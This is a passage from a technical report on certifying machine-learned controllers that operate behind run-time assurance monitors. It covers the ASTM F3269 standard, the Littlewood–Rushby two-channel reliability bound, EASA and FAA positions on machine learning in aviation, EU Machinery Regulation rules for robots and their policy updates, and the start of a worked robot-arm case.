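The applicant has to show that the aircraft is safe whenever it is within its predefined bounds. This needs its own evidence, because American Airlines Flight 587 lost its tail fin while flying within its speed limit. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, advise engineers to take the monitored properties from the safety case for the whole system, not from the software requirements of the function being monitored. Their example is an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines flamed out because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer issued correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate low-fuel warning took effect only if both fuel computers had failed. A monitor that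 checked the distribution of fuel among the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier.

The input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must meet their assurance level, and the applicant can show this with familiar evidence, such as the DO-178C process for software. ASTM F3269-21 does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so the applicant needs separate evidence that, for example, the monitor's program still meets its deadlines on the aircraft's own processor.

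Coverage has to match how operators will use the aircraft. Engineers may calculate it for winds up to 10 metres per second, but an operator may fly from a coastal site where 15 is common. The applicant can write the limit into the flight manual, but an assured check that prevents the learned function from engaging in stronger wind is better evidence.

ASTM also requires designers to detect and handle failures of the assured components. This matters because a monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one that has detected no problem. Suppose the monitor's hardware fails silently once in 100,000 hours on average. If technicians test it every 1,000 flight hours, a failure will go unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so the monitor will not be working about 0.5% of the time. If it tests itself before every two-hour flight, the figure falls to 0.001%. When a test finds a fault, the system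 must respond, usually by keeping the learned function disengaged.

### From the standard's text to testable requirements

ASTM wrote its requirements for many kinds of aircraft, so most of them contain no numbers and an engineer cannot test a particular drone against them directly. The standard gives three steps for closing that gap:

1. Use the standard to write requirements for the particular run-time assurance system.
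2. Put those requirements into the specification of the larger system.
3. Validate and verify them as part of that specification.

ASTM requires the monitor to activate a suitable recovery function when the aircraft exceeds the trigger threshold. For a drone with a geofence, engineers might turn this into "the monitor shall select flight termination within 0.2 seconds of the drone crossing the threshold". They then add this requirement to the drone's specification, with its assurance level and the hazard it addresses. Anyone who later changes the drone's speed or processor can see that the requirement needs to be reviewed.

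In validation, engineers check that they have written the right requirement. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 6 metres in 0.2 seconds, so the threshold must be inside the geofence by at least 6 metres plus the distance the drone travels while coming down. In verification, they check that the finished drone meets the requirement. They might simulate thousands of threshold crossings and time the response, including when the processor is busiest.

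Only the "shall" statements are mandatory. ASTM's warning against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor design uses "should", so an applicant could meet every requirement and still pair a bad controller with a good monitor. A regulator who wants to prevent this has to make the recommendation a condition of approval.

### Why testing cannot reach the target

Aviation's target for a catastrophic failure condition, one in a billion flight hours, is easier to understand as a share of the failures allowed across a whole fleet. Littlewood and Rushby use the example of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. Suppose each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system has ten catastrophic failure conditions. If the fleet is to have no more than about one such failure in its lifetime, each of the 100 failure conditions can occur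 at an average rate of no more than about one in a billion hours.

The statistical rule in EASA's drone guidance would require 3 billion failure-free hours to support a rate that low. The fleet in the example would need 10,000 years to fly them, and if the developer retrained the controller, the count would have to start again. Simulators can run faster than real time, but the result then depends on how well they reproduce rare events, which engineers know least about.

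Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, long before anyone proposed to certify a neural network. They also examined reliability growth models, which project future reliability from the faults found and fixed so far, but these models still required excessive testing.

Building two versions does not solve the problem either, because programs can share weaknesses just as sensors can. Littlewood and Rushby cite careful experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently, so engineers cannot multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. Some situations are harder than others, and one that makes the first program fail is more likely to make the second fail too.

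### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply the probability that one system fails by the probability that another has a design fault, without assuming that the two systems fail independently. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was faultless. It was instead required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

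Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of this, so they give B a probability of being imperfect. For a system that fails only if both channels fail, the argument is:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The inequality holds because a perfect B never fails. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The two probabilities can be multiplied because imperfection is a fixed property of B's design. If assessors already know both probabilities, learning that B has a flaw gives them no further information about whether A will fail on a particular occasion.

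An aircraft's controller works continuously instead of waiting for a demand, so the version for monitored aircraft uses a rate. If f is how often the controller violates a safety requirement, and p is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting this, then

failure rate ≤ f × p

Suppose a learned controller needs an intervention once in 1,000 hours, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the monitor is flawed. The bound is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one failure in ten million hours. That is a huge improvement on the controller alone, but it is still 100 times worse than the target for catastrophic failures. Other values give very different results:

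| Interventions needed | Chance that the monitor is flawed | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per hour | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion hours |

This argument is attractive because ordinary methods can support both numbers. A developer can estimate f from the interventions logged over a few thousand hours of representative flying, excluding any that were not needed. The evidence for p is a simple design, a formal specification that captures the safety properties, a machine-checked proof that the software matches it, and tests without a failure. If a test reveals a failure, the developer can no longer claim perfection and has to replace the channel.

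The 1-in-10,000 figure is optimistic. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. They used 1 in 100 in their example because nobody had experience assessing such probabilities.

Because p measures an assessor's doubt, the bound also does not predict how often a real fleet will have accidents. In the example, the assessor is 99.99% confident that the monitor never misses a needed intervention. If the assessor is wrong, every aircraft has the same flaw. On the cautious assumption that a flawed monitor misses every needed intervention, a fleet flying 300,000 hours a year would then have 300 failures a year. The regulator should therefore require operators to report any missed intervention at once, and be ready to ground the fleet after the first.

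### What the bound leaves out

The controller and the monitor may share components, and a fault in a shared component can defeat both. Littlewood and Rushby account for this with a term, M, for the rate of failures caused by shared mechanisms such as sensors. They cite Qantas Flight 72, in which false data got past the aircraft's checks, as a reminder that sensor processing can be a single point of failure.

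Their analysis also ends when the monitor raises the alarm, and leaves the response to the rest of the aircraft. A case for run-time assurance needs one more number, the probability r that the recovery fails when the monitor calls on it. The bound then becomes

failure rate ≤ M + f × (p + r)

Suppose shared parts cause a failure once in ten million hours, and one recovery in 1,000 fails. With f and p as before, the rate is 1.2 failures per million hours, or about one in 830,000 hours. That is 12 times the simple bound, mostly because of failed recoveries. An applicant with limited money should probably spend it on the recovery function before trying to prove more about the monitor.

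Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures because engineers understand them better than design faults and their contribution to the failure rate is usually small by comparison. That contribution is not small if the monitor can fail silently. In this example, a monitor that is out of action 0.5% of the time would by itself add five failures per million hours.

The assessor's two estimates may also be linked. An assessor who sees the controller fail in a test may doubt that the developers understood the requirements, and so lose some confidence in the monitor too. Littlewood and Rushby expect this to matter less for a monitor that is very different from the controller and checks simple properties taken from the safety case. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later studied the problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Littlewood and Rushby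 also quote a rule from related research, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident in the figure for f and 90% confident in the figure for p, the doubts are 5% and 10%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident in the product of the two figures.

A monitor can also cause harm by acting when it should not. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40° per second as implausible and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the displays. The monitor worked as specified, so a proof that its software was perfect would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the property it checked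 was a poor sign of the fault it was meant to detect. An applicant therefore needs evidence from realistic emergencies, as well as normal flights, that the trigger condition reliably indicates the intended fault.

### How much to prove about the learned function

ASTM presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for the unassured function, although the introduction to F3269-21 also allows the two in combination. The regulator certifies the system that bounds the controller, so on this view an applicant without source code or development records for the controller can still make a complete safety case. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) examined the same idea for NASA in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that run-time assurance is easily mistaken for a way of certifying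 complex flight controllers themselves.

EASA wants evidence about the learned function itself. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) argues that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it. The agency expects applicants to show how they collected, selected and labelled their data, and to show that the data represent the conditions of use. It also expects robustness tests, monitoring after deployment, and a workable role for the people involved.

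EASA calls much of this learning assurance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe it as an extension of conventional development assurance to training data and model performance. Applicants must set quantified limits on how well the model generalises to new inputs, and show that its performance does not degrade when it is moved from the training computers to the aircraft's. EASA will at first accept learned components only at assurance levels C and D, and only if developers trained them offline from labelled examples. This excludes policies trained by trial and error, which are common in robotics.

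The FAA has preferred to learn from individual applications. The principles in FAA (2024) include using existing regulations as far as possible, proceeding in small steps and relying on industry standards. When an applicant proposes something new, the agency can record an agreed way to comply in an issue paper that applies to that project.

Collins Aerospace used this process for a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces a slower conventional calculation. Collins chose a level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the network had to meet its full assurance requirements even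 though it was only one part of the software.

The FAA and EASA also differ over what kind of evidence matters most. The FAA is concerned that the machine learning standard industry is drafting puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs.

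ASTM's approach is convincing for hazards that the monitor fully covers. If an assured system will keep a drone inside a geofence whatever its controller does, reviewing the training images does little more to protect people outside. But EASA's approach is necessary for hazards that the monitor cannot recognise.

The two-channel argument needs design assurance for the monitor to support p, and evidence about the learned function to support f. Answering EASA's questions about data also helps to show whether an intervention rate measured in tests will hold in service. An applicant who cannot support any value for f must go back to assuming that the controller always misbehaves.

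Some regulators also question design-time assurance. Littlewood and Rushby cite a group of certification experts from the Americas and Europe who were not sure that any amount of development work could show critical software to be free of faults. The group recommended adding fault tolerance, such as a second, different implementation. That supports adding a monitor to well-developed software, but not skipping the development work.

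### Where the approaches can be combined

FAA-sponsored research on "overarching properties" offers a way to put both kinds of evidence into one argument. Instead of prescribing a development process, it asks the applicant to show that the product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely capture what the product should do.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements in the conditions it can be expected to face.
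- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements did not call for does no unacceptable harm.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied the three properties to a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline after landing. Each of three cameras feeds its own neural network, which estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A filter in front of each network blocks images unlike those the network was trained on. A conventional flight management system then combines the three estimates and steers the aircraft through the autopilot.

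Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because engineers cannot trace the network's parts to requirements. An ordinary image that passes the filter may still produce a wrong answer if the training data included nothing like it. Paul and colleagues accept that requirements on the network cannot remove this risk, and allow downstream equipment to handle it. In their example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They describe their method as mainly design-time assurance, but here it depends on a check during operation, much as F3269 does.

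That check is weaker than an independent monitor, because three networks trained on the same data could agree on a wrong position. The network in the study was trained on 179,327 simulated images taken in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies. Its squared error at night was four to six times its squared error in the other conditions, so three copies would all be least accurate at night. The check would also announce nothing if two networks agreed on a wrong answer and the third was right. In an aircraft without a pilot, other equipment would have to act on the announcement. Adding a monitor based on different sensors, like the one Collins Aerospace built for taxiing, would make the argument for innocuity much stronger.

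Paul and colleagues also propose "hybrid certification", in which the neural network gets the new kind of argument while conventional software and hardware follow the existing standards. That suits run-time assurance, because the monitor, switch and recovery function can go through the ordinary process. One safety case could draw on all of these approaches:

| Claim | Main evidence | Where the method comes from |
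|---|---|---|
| The requirements and bounds are right | Hazard analysis, agreed operating conditions | Overarching properties, F3269 |
| The learned function seldom needs the monitor | Data quality, robustness, representative tests | EASA's learning assurance, the FAA's model properties |
| The monitor and recovery function work | Conventional development assurance, proof | DO-178C and related standards |
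| Unexpected behaviour does no unacceptable harm | Coverage, fault injection, recovery tests | F3269, overarching properties |
| The regulator accepts the method | An agreement for the particular project | FAA issue paper or EASA special condition |

Existing aircraft guidelines offer a possible starting point. According to Littlewood and Rushby, they suggest that a level A system can consist of a level C operational channel with a level A monitor. A learned function at level C would also fall within the range EASA is prepared to consider first. The developer would have to produce far more evidence about the controller than F3269 requires, but much less than level A normally does.

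This route is still uncertain. The guidelines assume that conventional methods can bring the operational channel to level C, and EASA refuses to lower a learned component's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system. The applicant would have to persuade the agency that the independent monitor itself justifies level C.

### What regulators had accepted by the end of 2026

In Europe, most of the new material is still in draft. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. On 3 June 2026, it published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI. In September, EASA was still presenting both as proposals that would support later rules.

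Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals of machine-learning applications by the end of 2025, under conditions written for each project. EASA's September 2026 paper lists guidance and research among the agency's recent work but no approvals. The paper is not a register of approvals, so it may omit some.

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been drafting ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that could bring the two regulators together. The standard would give machine learning its own development process, linked to the existing standards for systems, software and hardware. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee planned to limit the first edition to levels C and D because its members had not agreed on guidance for A and B. That edition will therefore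 not directly help a developer with a learned function at level A.

The FAA sponsored two reports published in June and July 2026. The first, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), covers a 2021–2024 project that assessed run-time assurance among other ways to reduce risk. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. These recommendations suggest that run-time assurance under the existing rules is not enough by itself. The second, Paul and colleagues' runway study, carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. NASA researchers Brat and Pai have also written recommendations to inform the FAA about monitors, backup functions and their integration.

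No public record shows that the FAA, EASA or any other aviation regulator has accepted F3269 as a means of compliance. The FAA has a clear procedure for accepting ASTM standards. In *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022), for example, the agency announced it would accept a different ASTM standard, with some additions, for drones that broadcast their identity. No such notice is known for F3269, although ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active and an FAA software specialist contributed the standard's machine-learning example. An applicant may have agreed to use parts of F3269 in a project whose papers are not public.

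There is also no known certified aircraft that flies a learned function behind a monitor and recovery function in the way F3269 describes. The closest cases each lack something:

| Case | What it lacks as a precedent |
|---|---|
| Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16 | The aircraft is military, and the unassured function is the pilot |
| Learned controllers on the X-62A | The aircraft is experimental and carries safety pilots |
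| Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude network | The network only advises the pilot, and the public record shows an agreed method of compliance, not an aircraft in service |
| NASA's small drones | These were research flights |

In the NASA flights, a run-time assurance system worked independently of an unassured autopilot (Ancel, 2024). The system assessed risk in flight and could carry out a contingency plan automatically or through the pilot. The flights used the same division of work as F3269 on real aircraft, but they did not have to satisfy a certification authority.

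The first applicant will therefore have to negotiate the use of F3269 with the regulator. Starting before the design is fixed would be sensible, since the regulator may ask for training records the developer would not otherwise have kept. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions for this reason. A function whose failure would have minor consequences is the best candidate, because the two-channel bound can meet a modest target with numbers a developer can support.

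## Approving and updating a learned controller on a robot

An aircraft developer needs approval from an authority that examines the design, but a robot manufacturer usually assesses its own robot, declares that it meets the law and sells it without such approval. A learned controller can therefore reach a factory much sooner than a cockpit, often without anyone outside the company checking the safety argument.

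### Who approves a robot

The Machinery Directive of 2006 still governs new robots in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. The original date was 14 January, but a correction changed it, according to *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by the compliance software maker IBF Solutions.

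Under both laws, the manufacturer of an ordinary robot assesses its risks, reduces them, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. National authorities mostly check products already on sale. The Regulation lets them request the source code if they need it to check compliance, though the code would reveal little about a neural network.

The Regulation has a list of products that need stricter assessment. Robots as such are not on it, but some of the parts that keep them safe are:

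| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A robot with conventional safety functions | The manufacturer |
| A device that detects people, or a logic unit for safety functions | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards covering every relevant requirement; otherwise an independent body |
| A safety function that uses self-evolving machine learning | Always an independent body |

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow one are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026), in late April the Commission was still preparing its first decision citing standards under the new Regulation. Without those citations, the maker of a new safety scanner would need an independent body to assess it, and a robot maker would have to show compliance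 without the presumption.

A robot arm is often sold without a gripper or a specific task, and the law treats it as partly completed machinery. The integrator, the company that adds the gripper, fences and task, becomes the manufacturer of the finished machine and has to assess the risks of that installation. A factory that builds a robot cell for its own use has the same duty. Two identical arms may need different speed limits because one works behind a fence and the other beside a workbench. If a developer sells one learned policy to 50 integrators, they may produce 50 risk assessments, most of which the developer may never see.

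The United States has no federal process for approving industrial robot designs either. Employers are responsible for workplace safety, and the industry relies on a national version of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The rules for home robots are less settled. The EU Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under certain electrical and radio equipment laws, so a kitchen robot sold to consumers may need assessment under different rules.

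### Safety functions that ignore the task program

ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the finished application. Both require safety functions such as emergency stops and limits on speed or position, and ISO 13849 is used to rate how reliably each function works. These ratings don't depend on the task program, so a learned policy can replace it without changing them, as long as the policy's commands reach the motors only through the same safety functions.

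Level d is the usual requirement for an industrial robot's main safety functions, generally with two channels so that one fault does not disable the function. The 2025 edition accepts less for some small, slow robots with little force, and an integrator's risk assessment may demand more. The levels correspond to these failure rates:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures of the safety function per hour |
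|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

For large aeroplanes, the limits on failure probability per flight hour are one in 100,000 for failure conditions that call for design assurance level C, one in 10 million for level B and one in a billion for level A. If only failure rates are compared, performance level d falls between C and B, and even the rates for performance level e are at least ten times the limit for A.

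That comparison is only rough, because the aviation limits apply to a harmful condition of the aircraft, while the machinery figures apply to one safety function. A robot's safety function can fail without hurting anyone if someone finds the fault before the function is needed. The machinery figures also mainly describe hardware failures, whereas aviation's assurance levels set how carefully engineers must look for design mistakes. A level d rating therefore does not show that a function's software would pass an aviation assessment at level C.

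Even at the same performance level, a safety function can leave a robot unprotected far more often if the policy needs it more often. Suppose a level d function fails once in a million hours without any sign, and a test before each eight-hour shift finds the fault. If the policy needs the function about once an hour, most faults will leave the robot without protection when it needs it before the next test, which will happen about nine times in ten million hours. If the policy needs the function once in 1,000 hours, only about one fault in 250 will do so, and the rate falls to four in a billion hours.

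### What F3269 would add

An industrial robot already has a monitor (the safety controller), a recovery function (usually a stop) and a way to override the task program. An integrator who follows ISO 10218 has therefore done much of what ASTM F3269 specifies, but applying F3269 as well would still improve four parts of the work.

The most useful addition is an explicit calculation of coverage. An integrator can watch a conventional program run through its whole cycle and check each position for places where someone might get trapped, but a learned policy may reach for the same part along a different path every time. The assessment therefore has to cover every movement the safety functions permit, including ones nobody has seen the policy make. Adding the hazard-by-hazard table suggested earlier would show whether a monitor and a suitable recovery function work for all of those movements.

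F3269 would also let robot builders use data from sensors that aren't safety-rated, as long as an input manager checks it. Safety controllers normally take their inputs only from safety-rated devices, which keeps out doubtful data but leaves few measurements to work with. With an input manager comparing their readings, two ordinary temperature sensors of different types could be used to stop a robot from handing someone a hot pan. ISO 13849 already lets machinery engineers build a safety-rated function from ordinary parts if the redundancy and fault detection are good enough. The builder would still have to prove that the input manager's checks are adequate.

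Rules already govern how robots restart. The European Union normally requires someone to restart a machine deliberately, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if that creates no hazard. Releasing an emergency stop button must only permit a restart, not trigger it. These rules protect people from unexpected movement, but don't address whether the controller is fit to take over again. ASTM lets the monitor return control once the unassured function's behaviour has become acceptable. That condition is more useful for a learned policy, which may have stopped in a position not covered in its training.

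Finally, F3269 would encourage integrators to design recoveries that do more than stop the robot, which the Machinery Regulation allows. Under the regulation, an emergency stop must not create additional risks and must, where necessary, trigger protective movements or allow them. The machine must also not drop a piece it is holding, even if the power fails. An arm that backs away from a trapped hand could therefore satisfy the law better than one that stops in place, but its builder would have to assure the backing-away movement too. That takes much more work than assuring a brake and isn't worth it for many factory arms.

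### Learning outside and inside the safety function

The easiest way to decide whether a network is part of a safety function is to check whether the risk assessment still holds when the network gives the worst possible output. If it does, the network is not part of the safety function. This is true of a policy that chooses how to grasp a box, provided that conventional limits on speed, force and position deal with every hazard of a bad grasp. A network that detects people and triggers the arm to stop is part of the safety function.

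Whether a network is part of the safety function can depend on what the manufacturer claims for it. Suppose a network slows the arm when it predicts that someone will approach, while a safety laser scanner still stops the arm at the required distance. The network makes the work smoother and may prevent needless stops. It stays outside the safety function as long as the risk assessment does not rely on it and it can only lower the speed. If the integrator later moves the scanner's boundary closer because the network works well, the network becomes part of the safety function.

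The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), makes the same division. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second case is the arrangement in F3269. A late draft of the report (ISO/IEC, 2023) has one clause on detecting when to switch away from an AI component and another on a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits. These correspond closely to the full switch and the safety filter in aviation research. The draft also includes a robotics example.

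TR 5469 contains guidance rather than requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim compliance with it. Its planned successor, TS 22440, would set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry for the German version of Part 1 of TS 22440, describes requirements for the same three cases, to be used alongside existing functional-safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

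The division has a legal consequence under the Machinery Regulation, which requires an independent body to assess any safety component that performs its safety function through machine learning and whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving". The body must also assess such a system when it is built into a machine, but only that system. A robot maker does not need a second assessment just because it installs a separately sold component that an independent body has already assessed.

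Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, thinks it does, even if the network is a policy trained by trial and error and then frozen. On a literal reading, a frozen network no longer evolves, and the Regulation's preamble exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving". But the exemption also describes that software as programmed only to execute certain automated functions, which describes a trained network poorly. The preamble's reasons for requiring outside assessment are data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network can have all four.

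Intertek's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, although Intertek sells testing and so benefits from a broad reading. A manufacturer with a frozen person-detection network should plan for independent assessment until the Commission gives a clear answer, which may take a while. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Machinery Expert Group endorsed four chapters of official guidance on 5 November 2026, but the drafting group had not agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. The guidance will not be legally binding.

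The law still limits a policy outside the safety function if the policy keeps learning in service. The Regulation requires the control system of a self-evolving, autonomous machine to keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". A conventional position limit can enforce the movement space, but enforcing the task is harder for a job such as handing out medicine, where no motion limit can detect a mistake. The Regulation also requires that the machine can be corrected at any time and that any changes it makes to its own settings or rules do not lead to a hazard.

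These rules give manufacturers an incentive to keep learning out of the safety function, since they can then assess the robot themselves. That incentive is sensible for hazards that conventional limits fully cover. But where the limits don't cover a hazard, such as poisoning by a medicine robot, a manufacturer might call the robot's policy merely its task program and so avoid outside assessment of the only component that prevents the harm. The better reading is that a policy serves a safety function if the manufacturer relies on its accuracy to reduce a risk, though no official guidance yet confirms this.

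### The 2026 amendment

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

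Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to this move because AI now performs safety-critical functions whose failure can kill. That danger is real, but the move doesn't have to weaken protection. The amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and the Act's rules for AI in regulated products will start on the same date. The outcome depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write, and manufacturers may have to work without them for the first year and a half of the new Machinery Regulation.

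The amendment also narrows what the AI Act calls a safety component. It excludes systems used only for automation, convenience or better performance, with no bearing on safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its maker calls it. If assured limits make every failure of a learned policy harmless, it is hard to argue that the policy is a safety component, but it looks like one if the limits leave any hazard uncovered. Even then, the Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment, so a policy on a self-assessed robot could still avoid the stricter rules.

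### When an update needs a new assessment

Developers of learned policies expect to retrain them often. ASTM claims that run-time assurance lets developers rapidly redesign the unassured function during and after certification. For a robot, this claim holds only if the safety case assumed nothing about how well the old policy behaved and the new policy does the same job with the same tools, loads and limits. ASTM also recommends partitioning. If the policy runs on its own computer, for example, a larger network cannot take processing time from the monitor.

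Even then, the developer should repeat the tests of how the policy resumes after an interruption. Most other changes need more work:

| Change | Does the earlier assessment still hold? |
|---|---|
| Better grasping of the same parts | Usually, if the policy needs the monitor no more often |
| A new task or type of object | Only if the existing bounds cover its hazards |
| A new gripper or a heavier load | No, because stopping distance, grip and likely injuries may change |
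| Faster movement below the existing speed limit | Usually, but interventions may become more frequent |
| A higher speed limit | No, because engineers must recalculate stopping and separation distances |
| Evidence about the old policy supported the safety case | No, because the developer needs new evidence |

Raising a robot arm's speed limit in software increases its stopping distance. An arm that brakes at 2 m/s² stops in about 6 centimetres from 0.5 metres per second, but needs 25 centimetres from 1 metre per second. With the old braking threshold, an arm moving at the new limit would travel about 19 centimetres further than its designers intended.

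More frequent interventions are easier to miss because the safety system itself has not changed. In the earlier example, an update that raised the demand from once in 1,000 hours to once an hour would make unprotected demands about 220 times as frequent. Mechanical parts also wear out sooner. For a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that cuts power to the motors, ISO 13849 estimates the mean time to a dangerous failure as

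t = B / (0.1 × n)

Here t is in years, B is the number of operations after which 10% of samples have failed dangerously, and n is the number of operations per year. Suppose B is one million and the robot works 4,000 hours a year. With one stop an hour, t is 2,500 years. With one stop a minute, t is about 42 years, and a fleet of 1,000 robots could average about 24 dangerous failures a year. ISO 13849 also limits the part's working life to B/n years, so technicians would have to replace it after about four years instead of 250. A policy update that makes the robot stop more often can therefore invalidate a performance level, even if no safety-rated part changes.

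European law uses a looser test for when a change requires a new conformity assessment. A change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The hazard or risk must also require either extra guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Anyone who makes such a change professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a factory that retrains a policy on its own data could become legally responsible for the robot's conformity.

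By that definition, an update the manufacturer planned is never a substantial modification. The manufacturer should have covered it in the original risk assessment, and a general promise of "periodic improvements to the policy" would not be enough. A useful plan would name the permitted tasks, tools, loads and speeds, the highest acceptable intervention rate, and the tests each new version must pass. An update within the plan could go ahead after passing those tests, and any other update would need a new assessment. An unplanned update might also fall outside the definition if a lower speed limit were enough to control the new risk. The developer should still reassess it, because the old safety case no longer describes the robot.

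### Records and reasons to stop

The law already requires the manufacturer to keep the technical file for at least ten years. The control system must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. For self-evolving machines, it must also keep data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. The five-year log might omit new versions of a policy that the manufacturer places outside the safety function, but a separate rule requires the machine to record evidence of changes to its installed software.

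An operator needs a fuller record to find out whether the safety case still holds:

- the version of the policy, the safety settings, and the tool fitted
- hours worked on each task
- every intervention, with the measurement that triggered it, the policy's command at that moment, the recovery used and how the policy regained control
- every case in which the monitor should have acted but did not
- results of safety-function tests, including measured stopping distances

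Recording operating hours matters as much as recording interventions, because ten stops in a week mean little without knowing how long the robots ran. The operator should also send these records to the policy's developer, who may be able to recognise the same strange event at six sites when staff at a single factory may dismiss it.

After a missed intervention or an injury, the robot should stay out of service until someone has explained what happened. If the cause could be in the policy or the monitor's design, every robot with the same version may be affected. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that has reason to believe a product does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities if the product presents a risk.

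The limit on the intervention rate should be chosen in advance, or people will get used to a rising rate. If the safety case allows one intervention per 1,000 hours, and 20 robots work 100 hours each in a week, the operator should expect about two interventions that week. If interventions occur independently at the permitted rate, fewer than one week in 200 will have seven or more, so a week with seven is a good reason to go back to the previous policy and investigate. New versions should also start on only a few robots. Two robots would take five weeks to work 1,000 hours, which is enough to notice a policy that triggers its monitor every day, but not enough to show that the new version meets the limit.

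## Worked case: a learned policy on a robot arm near people

This example uses an invented robot cell in a small factory. An arm bolted to the floor picks metal parts from a tray and sorts them into bins, and a learned policy chooses its movements from camera images. The cell has no fence because workers walk up several times an hour to replace full bins. Every value below is an assumption that an integrator would replace with a measurement or a figure from a standard.

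| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Arm's top speed | 1.0 m/s |
| Arm's reduced speed | 0.25 m/s |
| Person's walking speed | 1.6 m/s |
| Reaction time, from detection to the start of braking | 0.1 s |
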